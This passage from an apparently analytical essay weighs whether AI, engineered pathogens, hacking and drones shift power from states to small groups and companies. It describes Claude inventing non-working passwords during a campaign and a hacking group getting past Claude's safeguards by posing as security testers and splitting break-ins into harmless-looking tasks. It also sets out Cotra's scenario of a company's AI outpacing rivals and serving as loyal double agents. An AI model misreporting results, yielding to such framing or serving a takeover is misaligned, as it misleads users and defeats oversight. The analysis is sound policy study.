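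A laboratory trial produced very different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a stand-in virus that isn't known to cause disease.

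Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the others did, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. People with AI got further, leading at 21 of 22 steps, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

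Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the whole process, but it makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely. Two smaller laboratory trials are consistent with this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one by Anthropic with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten. In the pilot, the AI group did somewhat better, but the numbers were too small to mean much.

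AI companies report their own tests in the system cards they publish with new models. These tests mostly cover planning on paper, where the evidence that AI helps has become hard to dismiss. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give real help. OpenAI has taken similar precautions since July 2025. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

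Reflection's more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test of whether the company's model Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model already in use. The novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the study was too small for statistical significance. The comparison is also a problem because it measures only what one more model adds to the danger. A series of developers could each find that their model added very little while the help available to everyone kept growing.

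### Can AI teach what nobody has written down?

The usual objection to alarm about AI and pathogens generalizes Danzig's point about Aum. Much of what a biologist knows is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. A model trained on text can't pass on what no one wrote down, and a novice who can't tell that an experiment is going wrong won't know what to ask. The trial by Hong and colleagues appears to support this objection.

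Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with a supervisor or weeks without one, learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the foundational skills, which many people have. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022 alone.

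This argument may imply too many attacks. If basic skills were enough, very many people could already carry out an attack, and the absence of successful ones would need another explanation. If a million people had been able to do so for the past twenty years, the model's figures would predict about two successes, with only a 14% chance of none. So either an attack takes more than basic skill, or the share of people willing to attempt one is well below one in a million. Both possibilities are somewhat reassuring, although twenty years without a successful attack can't rule out a rate of one every fifty years.

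A better reply comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the research institute RAND that re-examined the same trial using the participants' chats and notebooks. One step required people to choose the right materials, which they could in principle do at a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (about 21%) succeeded at the bench. But many of the 56 had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%.

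Bad advice from the models is therefore a large part of the explanation, and AI developers can improve that advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The 41% probably overstates the novices' ability, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, the 2025 result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites work showing that frontier models can now accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA, though that is still some way from a novice following the instructions successfully.

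AI may help trained people more than it helps novices. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found its Claude models being used for worrying biological research, and the users in all five were scientists. In this section's model, AI would then raise the chance of success among the thousand before it created the million.

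Forecasters expect a smaller effect than the formula suggests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a future trial showing fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is reasonable if much of the risk comes from experts, governments and accidents, which novice uplift doesn't affect.

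### Screening DNA orders

Even with the best advice, an attacker who starts from a genetic sequence has to turn it into physical DNA, and most people do that by ordering it from a company. Mehta and Hopkins call this step the key chokepoint. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Large suppliers have done this voluntarily since the late 2000s, and their industry consortium set common rules so that a customer refused by one firm could not simply go to another.

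The United States issued a stricter DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline set by President Trump's executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders with software that a government agency has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop DNA printers, which must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

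The federal screening requirement doesn't bind anyone who works without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and the requirement wouldn't cover a private buyer with bad intentions either. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. Major American suppliers support such a law, partly because careful firms now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

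The rules are looser still elsewhere. The United Kingdom has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, though some of its biggest suppliers belong to the industry consortium and say they screen. American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases, so a rule covering every supplier that sells to them could affect roughly half of all orders.

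Screening also has a technical weakness, because software that looks for known dangerous sequences can miss new ones, and AI tools make new ones easier to design. But legislators could close the main gaps with a statute, at modest cost and with the industry's support. States have been slow to use a control available to them, which is a different failing from the loss of power that Suleyman predicts.

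### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Screening would do little to stop people from making a weapon out of ordinary materials. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would follow if someone invented such a weapon. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Physics happens to make nuclear weapons hard to build, but the scientists who discovered fission could not have known that in advance.

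The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of half of global output for more than a decade. The default condition has three features:

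- Police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In the model, those few are the share of people willing to attack. Bostrom thinks some such people will always exist, so he focuses mainly on the other two features. He argues that a world that drew a black ball would be safe only with preventive policing good enough to catch almost every attempt, and global governance strong enough to make every country do that policing, because an attack could begin in any country that didn't. He accepts that both the policing and the governance could be dangerous.

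One objection is that the hypothesis is almost impossible to test. A long run without a black ball could equally mean that there aren't any or that humanity has been lucky. Bostrom can answer that people who want to carry on as before face the same uncertainty, but a merely possible danger is a poor reason to create a permanent worldwide police system.

The policing would also make many mistakes. Suppose a million people are able to attack and one is willing. A detection method that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand would still flag about 1,000 innocent people along with, at best, the one attacker. Police could investigate 1,000 people discreetly, but they would have to watch the whole million to find them, and constant surveillance might embitter some people enough to make them willing to attack. A government that watched everyone, with no outside power to restrain it,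 could also bring about the dystopia that Suleyman fears. No existing body could set up such a system, and the most powerful states would have to agree to limits on their own sovereignty.

A less drastic approach to pathogens is to make attacks less deadly. Vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection all reduce the harm from an outbreak without anyone needing to identify the attacker beforehand. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds its programme for American biosecurity around this idea. These measures also protect against natural epidemics, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. They would be less useful against a pathogen that spread faster than governments could respond, or against a black ball that wasn't biological.

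### Mass death and the authority of the state

An attack that killed millions would be a catastrophe even if it did not end any state's authority. The COVID-19 pandemic offers some evidence about whether it would. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and no state collapsed because of it.

In the short run, most states became more powerful. In spring 2020 governments closed schools, shops and borders and told billions of people to stay at home, and most people did. The British government's furlough scheme paid part of the wages for more than 11 million jobs in total, which required the infrastructural power that Mann described. Some leaders used the emergency to escape normal limits. Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date, though it withdrew that power in June.

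The political scientist Damien Bol and colleagues compared survey answers from before and after lockdowns began in western Europe, and found that lockdowns modestly increased trust in government and satisfaction with democracy. The increase faded in many countries as the pandemic went on. Earlier epidemics suggest that damage to trust can last. The economists Cevat Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka found that people who live through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 have less confidence in political institutions and leaders for many years afterwards.

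Governments also lost some of their new powers. By late 2021 more than half of American states had passed laws limiting what public health officials could order. China had kept some of the strictest controls in the world. Protests broke out in several cities there in November 2022, and the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks. A government whose public has lost patience with such controls might find the next epidemic harder to manage, even with the same hospitals and police.

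COVID-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, and power stations and food deliveries kept running. An engineered pathogen could be far deadlier, and if enough police officers, nurses and drivers stayed at home, a government might lose its capacity to act while keeping its legal authority. The Black Death, a closer match for such a death toll, killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. Yet the English crown issued rules to hold down wages in 1349 and was fighting France again within a few years. Medieval kingdoms had much less to keep running than modern states do, so their survival is only partly reassuring.

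A deliberate attack differs from a natural epidemic because people can blame the government for failing to stop it. But a single attack often unites people behind their government. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, trust in the US government reached its highest level in three decades. Japanese police raided Aum's buildings two days after the Tokyo attack and arrested its leader within two months, and the state executed him in 2018. A government would find a series of attacks harder to survive politically. In a democracy, voters might accept surveillance that they would once have refused, which could strengthen the state and leave its citizens less free.

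Disease has helped bring down a state when a rival was ready to take over. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population. Hernán Cortés, who had Spanish soldiers and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, captured the city the following year and governed it. A small group with a pathogen would have no such army with which to take over.

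## Cyberattacks and drones without an army

Someone who can't recruit an army may be able to replace part of it with AI and drones. AI can now do much of the work of breaking into a large company's network, which used to take a team of skilled hackers. Bombing a military base used to take an air force, but small drones have given insurgents and drug cartels a way to attack from the air. Hacking and drones are a better test of Suleyman's claim about asymmetry than pathogens are, because people have already used both against states many times.

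### Hacking with fewer hackers

In September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

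The hackers chose the targets and told Claude, falsely, that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They divided each break-in into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. AI agents then mapped the network, searched for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data by value. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Most of the tools were standard ones that anyone can download, so the benefit of using AI was the labour it saved.

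Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. A government backed the hackers, so their campaign is evidence that AI makes state hackers more productive, which threatens the states they target but not states in general.

More recent cases involve people without a government behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. In about 34 hours, they took more than 2,100 digital access keys for over 40 corporate cloud accounts, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions a lone activist who targeted European political parties. Two undergraduates in Hunan,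 China, targeted about fifty organisations and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, and it sees only what people do with its own models. None of these hackers used its strongest models. After analysing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk hackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they organise AI agents, not in technical skill. Organising agents also takes skill, but one person can do it without recruiting anybody.

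### What the strongest models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers tested it. They put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a security flaw. The model then worked alone, reading the code, running the program and checking its guesses.

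It found thousands of serious flaws that nobody had known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

To make much use of a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into a working attack, and the improvement at this step was even larger. Starting from flaws in one component of the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack before going home and had a working one the next morning.

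AI gave novices much less help in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. One likely reason is that tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier in hacking than in biology. An AI agent can try an attack on a copy of the target, see at once whether it worked and try again, without having to grow cells or learn manual skills.

Anthropic sells these models, so outside tests are stronger evidence than its own. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

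According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May post by the AI Security Institute, a newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to solve a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind, finishing The Last Ones in three of ten.

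The institute also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. That length had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both new models beat the trend. They did so well on the longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, that the institute could no longer measure their limit properly.

Both simulated networks were easy targets because the models started with access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The results are good evidence about small organisations with weak security, such as a town council, and much weaker evidence about a central bank or an army.

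### Who got to defend themselves first

Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix software flaws before attackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that could use the model from the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Choosing these partners made sense for defence because a company that fixes a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the update.

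In May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. But finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. The number was low partly because the usual deadline is 90 days, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies that could repair their own code were faster. In three weeks, customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws.

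Anthropic decided who got the first protection with Mythos Preview, a choice that governments usually make when vaccines are first distributed in an epidemic. No government was among the partners it named at the launch. CyberScoop reported in June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in 15 countries, which probably still left most of the world's states with no participant. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, on Anthropic's terms. The company's control over access isn't final, however. In June the American government forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks.

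### Killing without soldiers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned for years about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person directing them. A few people could launch a million of these weapons, whereas a million rifles need a million people to fire them. Russell therefore regards autonomous weapons as potential weapons of mass destruction, limited by the number an attacker can buy rather than the number of fighters they can recruit.

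The ratio of killers to killed is a simple way to express this. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the killing in Rwanda in 1994, an average of perhaps three victims each. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, more than 150 each. Small groups have therefore reached extreme ratios without AI, but the hijackers relied on surprise and died in the attack, so they couldn't repeat it. Someone with a warehouse full of autonomous weapons could attack again the next week, and wouldn't have to persuade thousands of soldiers to take part in a massacre.

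Armed groups are still a long way from this. In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) analysed 245 drone incidents in and around the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In the most ambitious, in March 2026, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport.

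Eighteen pilots flew the drones. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate from Ukrainian training data that the pilots needed about 8,600 hours of training, 180 practice drones and a wider team of around 54 people. The FLA used at least two people for every drone. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, and satellite images showed no major damage.

AI could replace drone pilots. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes Russian freelancers who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed each drone to choose its own target, which could be a person, and to detonate without anyone's approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for a rocket, but the rocket's test launch appears to have failed.

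With autonomous drones, an armed group would not need pilots or months of training, but it would still need the drones, explosives and a way to move them. Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones now limits groups in the Sahel more than a lack of skill does. Ukraine built an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. To get that many, a group would need its own industry or a state willing to supply it.

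### Who supplied the weapons

A state's involvement can be hard to see. On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities, at Abqaiq and Khurais, and briefly cut the country's oil production by about half. The Houthis, a movement that governs much of northern Yemen, claimed responsibility, but UN investigators concluded that they were unlikely to have launched the attack. The United States, Saudi Arabia and several European governments blamed Iran, which denied it. If those governments were right, one state attacked another, and the episode is weak evidence of what small groups can do.

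Both sides in Sudan's civil war also depend on foreign suppliers. According to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), the army gets drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt. Its enemy, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, gets it through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, whose government denies arming the group. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025. In Somalia, two jihadist groups are working with the Houthis to develop drones, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication. Iran arms the Houthis, so a sponsor's technology can reach groups the sponsor never chose to support.

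When a state arms rebels abroad, the government they fight may lose its monopoly on force, but the sponsor gains influence. Other governments can also press the sponsor to stop deliveries. States have long competed this way, and such cases are weak evidence that states in general are losing power.

Groups that buy or build their own drones fit Suleyman's argument better. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel in Mexico has a unit of drone operators who scout and attack rival gangs, according to Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025). *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones among Myanmar's armed groups to commercial parts, freely available knowledge and improvised workshops. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026)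 reports one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry's figure for 2025 is 333.

The Colombian count of 149 comes from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups that used drones in attacks over five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. But *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90% of the attacks in the Middle East and North Africa.

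### When attackers win and when defenders do

An attacker may need only one open flaw to get into a network, so the defender has to close nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker's AI finds ten serious flaws at random in the software that a ministry uses. The chance that the ministry has already fixed all ten depends heavily on how thorough it has been:

| Share of all serious flaws fixed | Chance that all ten are fixed |
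|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Fixing half the flaws gives almost no protection against this attacker, and most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few. By May, open-source maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The calculation overstates the danger in one way, because attackers and defenders with similar models will tend to find the same flaws, and the defenders can fix those first. A ministry can also detect an intruder and limit the damage.

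Large defenders also have the advantage of their own source code, more compute than most attackers and sometimes earlier access to the best models, and they can send a fix to millions of users at almost no cost. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers may gain more at first, but they expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They point to fuzzers, programs that test software with random inputs, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which are now a standard defensive tool.

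Attackers can also automate their work. A Russian espionage operation described by Anthropic used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Attackers used to need weeks to get around a new detection method, and now they may need very little time. The organisations most at risk are those with old software and nobody to update it, including many public bodies.

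Defence against drones costs more to extend to new sites than a software update, because every base needs its own equipment and has to stop each new drone separately. Lyammouri and Milnes simulated several levels of protection and found that a good mid-range system stopped about 90% of ordinary drones, but only 51% of those controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. A site with this system keeps about six interceptors ready, too few for an attack like the one at Gao.

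Even so, armed groups in the Sahel owe much of their success to the lack of defences against drones. Defenders used a counter-drone system in only ten of the 245 incidents. A rich state can protect its most important sites, and a small group will struggle to build enough drones to overwhelm those defences. Poor states with long borders and scattered outposts are much more exposed, and many of them had little control over their remote regions even before drones arrived.

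### More harm, but who rules?

Small groups are doing more harm with AI and drones, but there is little evidence that they are taking over the work of governing. State forces took part in 74% of the violent events that ACLED recorded in 2025, the highest share since its coverage became global six years ago. Worldwide deaths from terrorism fell that year, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026), even though drones were spreading. Most armed groups in the ICRC's survey had controlled or contested territory for at least four years, so they must have established themselves there before AI agents existed.

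No hacking group has come close to governing a population. In 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's government and disabled its tax and customs systems for weeks. Conti demanded a ransom and urged citizens to overthrow the government if it didn't pay. The president declared a national emergency and refused to pay, and Costa Ricans continued to obey their government. AI would let more groups attempt such attacks, perhaps against many ministries at once, but disabling a state's tax system doesn't enable a group to collect taxes itself.

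Groups that do take territory still depend on fighters. According to ACLED, JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, overran provincial capitals in Burkina Faso in 2025 using assault squads on motorcycles and other vehicles. In April 2026, JNIM and the separatist FLA seized Kidal, a town in northern Mali, from Malian and Russian troops. Drones helped, but the FLA's footage from Kidal shows only four drone strikes. Separatists had controlled the town without armed drones for most of the decade before November 2023.

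The Malian army bombed Kidal for months, and in early October the rebels withdrew without a fight. A month later, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), soldiers held the town, but the governor and the civil administration had not returned and almost all the inhabitants had left. The FLA was still in the region and said it had used drones against army positions at Anéfis on 5 November.

Mali's government has also gained power from AI. According to The Next Web, one consultant used Claude to build a system for the country's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Officials in the capital can track phones across most of the country, but they have not been able to reopen the governor's office in Kidal.

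## Companies that governments depend on

The consultant who built Mali's phone-tracking system used Claude, which belongs to an American company that Mali's government can't command. Many states likewise gain power from AI by buying it from somebody else. A seller gains power over a state that needs its product, can't make it and can't switch to another seller in time. The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of power in a 1945 study of foreign trade. The power comes from being able to interrupt trade, and it grows with the time and money the other side would need to adjust.

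Few governments could build a frontier model themselves. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, points out that machine learning began in publicly funded universities, but that by 2022 companies were releasing nearly all the significant models. Governments can still switch suppliers because several companies sell models of similar quality. How much power those companies gain depends largely on whether governments can keep switching.

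### Starlink in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began with a cyberattack on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Two days later, a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX, which switched it on within hours. Ukrainian troops were soon using it to talk to one another, direct artillery and fly drones.

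In September 2022, Starlink wasn't working near Crimea, and Ukrainian officials asked SpaceX to extend it there for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and later added that American sanctions forbade service there without the government's approval. Many people wrongly believe that he switched Starlink off to stop the attack. Walter Isaacson wrote this in his 2023 biography of Musk and corrected it within days.

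A real shutdown may have happened later that month. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region while Ukraine was trying to retake it. According to Reuters, at least a hundred terminals lost service, soldiers lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson in November 2022.

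As far as anyone has shown, Musk made both decisions himself. Like the Mughal emperor facing the East India Company, Ukraine's government depended on a company based in another country, beyond the reach of its courts. It couldn't easily switch providers either. In early 2025, Starlink had about 7,000 satellites, while its main European competitor had about 650. SpaceX has also used its control to help Ukraine. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, it cut off terminals that Russian troops were using without permission.

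The American government has more influence over SpaceX, because it licenses the company's launches and radio frequencies. In 2023 the Pentagon also began paying for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave it some say over the service. But the government also depends on SpaceX. When President Trump and Musk quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to drop.

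### The technopolar thesis

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks such cases are part of a larger change. In his essay *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), he argued that the biggest technology companies had become geopolitical actors alongside states. He thought these companies had a form of sovereignty over the digital space where people increasingly work, talk and shop, because they design and run it. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts while he was still president.

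In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), Bremmer revised the thesis. He still thought the companies had gained power, but he no longer expected them mainly to compete with states. In the United States, technology leaders were merging their power with the government's. Musk, then working for Trump, was the obvious example. In China, the state had brought its technology companies under control.

The revised thesis fits the evidence better, because "sovereignty" was too strong a word for companies that a court can overrule. Even a company that makes rules for hundreds of millions of people can lose to a judge in a country where it wants to do business. In August 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge blocked Musk's social network X for defying court orders and froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts. X complied and paid its fines, and Brazilians regained access to the network in October.

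AI executives received treatment usually reserved for heads of state at the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies. InternetUA's *Новий світовий порядок* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Axios report, describes the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral sitting at the table with presidents and prime ministers. OpenAI's Sam Altman also met separately with many of them. But Altman told the leaders not to hand their responsibilities to companies like OpenAI, and said OpenAI would follow American law. He proposed an international forum to set standards for testing AI, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an American-led standards body. The executives used some of their access to ask governments to take charge, while also helping to shape the rules that would apply to them.

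### How a short lead could become a large one

Dependence would be much more dangerous if one company's AI were far better than everyone else's. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how that could happen. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues as follows:

1. As AI gets better at hacking, fraud, propaganda and flying drones, people will need AI to protect them from it, much as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars.
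2. Armies will come to depend on AI for the same reason.
3. The leading companies are only a few months apart today, so their products are fairly interchangeable.
4. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months will amount to a much larger gap in ability.
5. The leader's AI could then be so strong that neither ordinary institutions nor any other AI could defend people against it.

The company could then sell its best AI or keep it for itself. If it sold the AI, the police and the army would have to rely on the company's AI even for protection against the company. If it had trained that AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. If the company kept the AI, Cotra thinks it might use a vast AI workforce to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

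Most of the argument depends on step 4. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another when AI makes its research ten times as fast. Before its rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 30 months. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it is still only three months behind, but catching up would now take 30 months of work at the old speed.

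| Speed of research | A three-month lead, in months of old progress | Length of task the leader's AI can do, compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 1.8 times |
| Twice as fast | 6 | 3 times |
| Three times as fast | 9 | 6 times |
| Ten times as fast | 30 | 320 times |

The last column uses METR's November 2026 estimate that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles about every 3.6 months. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold over such a large jump. The table also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but researchers change jobs, spies steal secrets and companies copy one another's ideas, which would shrink the gap.

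### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The evidence so far does not show a speed-up close to tenfold. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

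Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, since a company can release models more often without making more progress each year. Where they conflict, the October report deserves more weight because it gave measurements.

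METR's figures are consistent with AI moderately speeding up AI development. In early 2025, METR estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Progress on that measure is now roughly twice as fast. AI's help accounts for an unknown part of the change, because companies have also spent far more on compute and staff since then.

A tenfold speed-up would require AI to eliminate 90% of the time that research takes, including time spent waiting for experiments. If AI eliminated only 80%, research would go five times as fast. Compute is the most likely bottleneck. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. That supports Cotra's view, because AI researchers could work on algorithms without new data centres. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps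 the most important resource" for AI research, since people need it to find out which ideas work.

Step 5 needs more than a lead in software. A company that wanted to defeat an army would have to build weapons, and drone factories are hard to hide. Its data centres use as much electricity as a city and are within reach of the police. A company with a large lead could threaten a state's computers long before it could threaten the state's army, because hacking doesn't require a factory.

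### Cotra's two remedies

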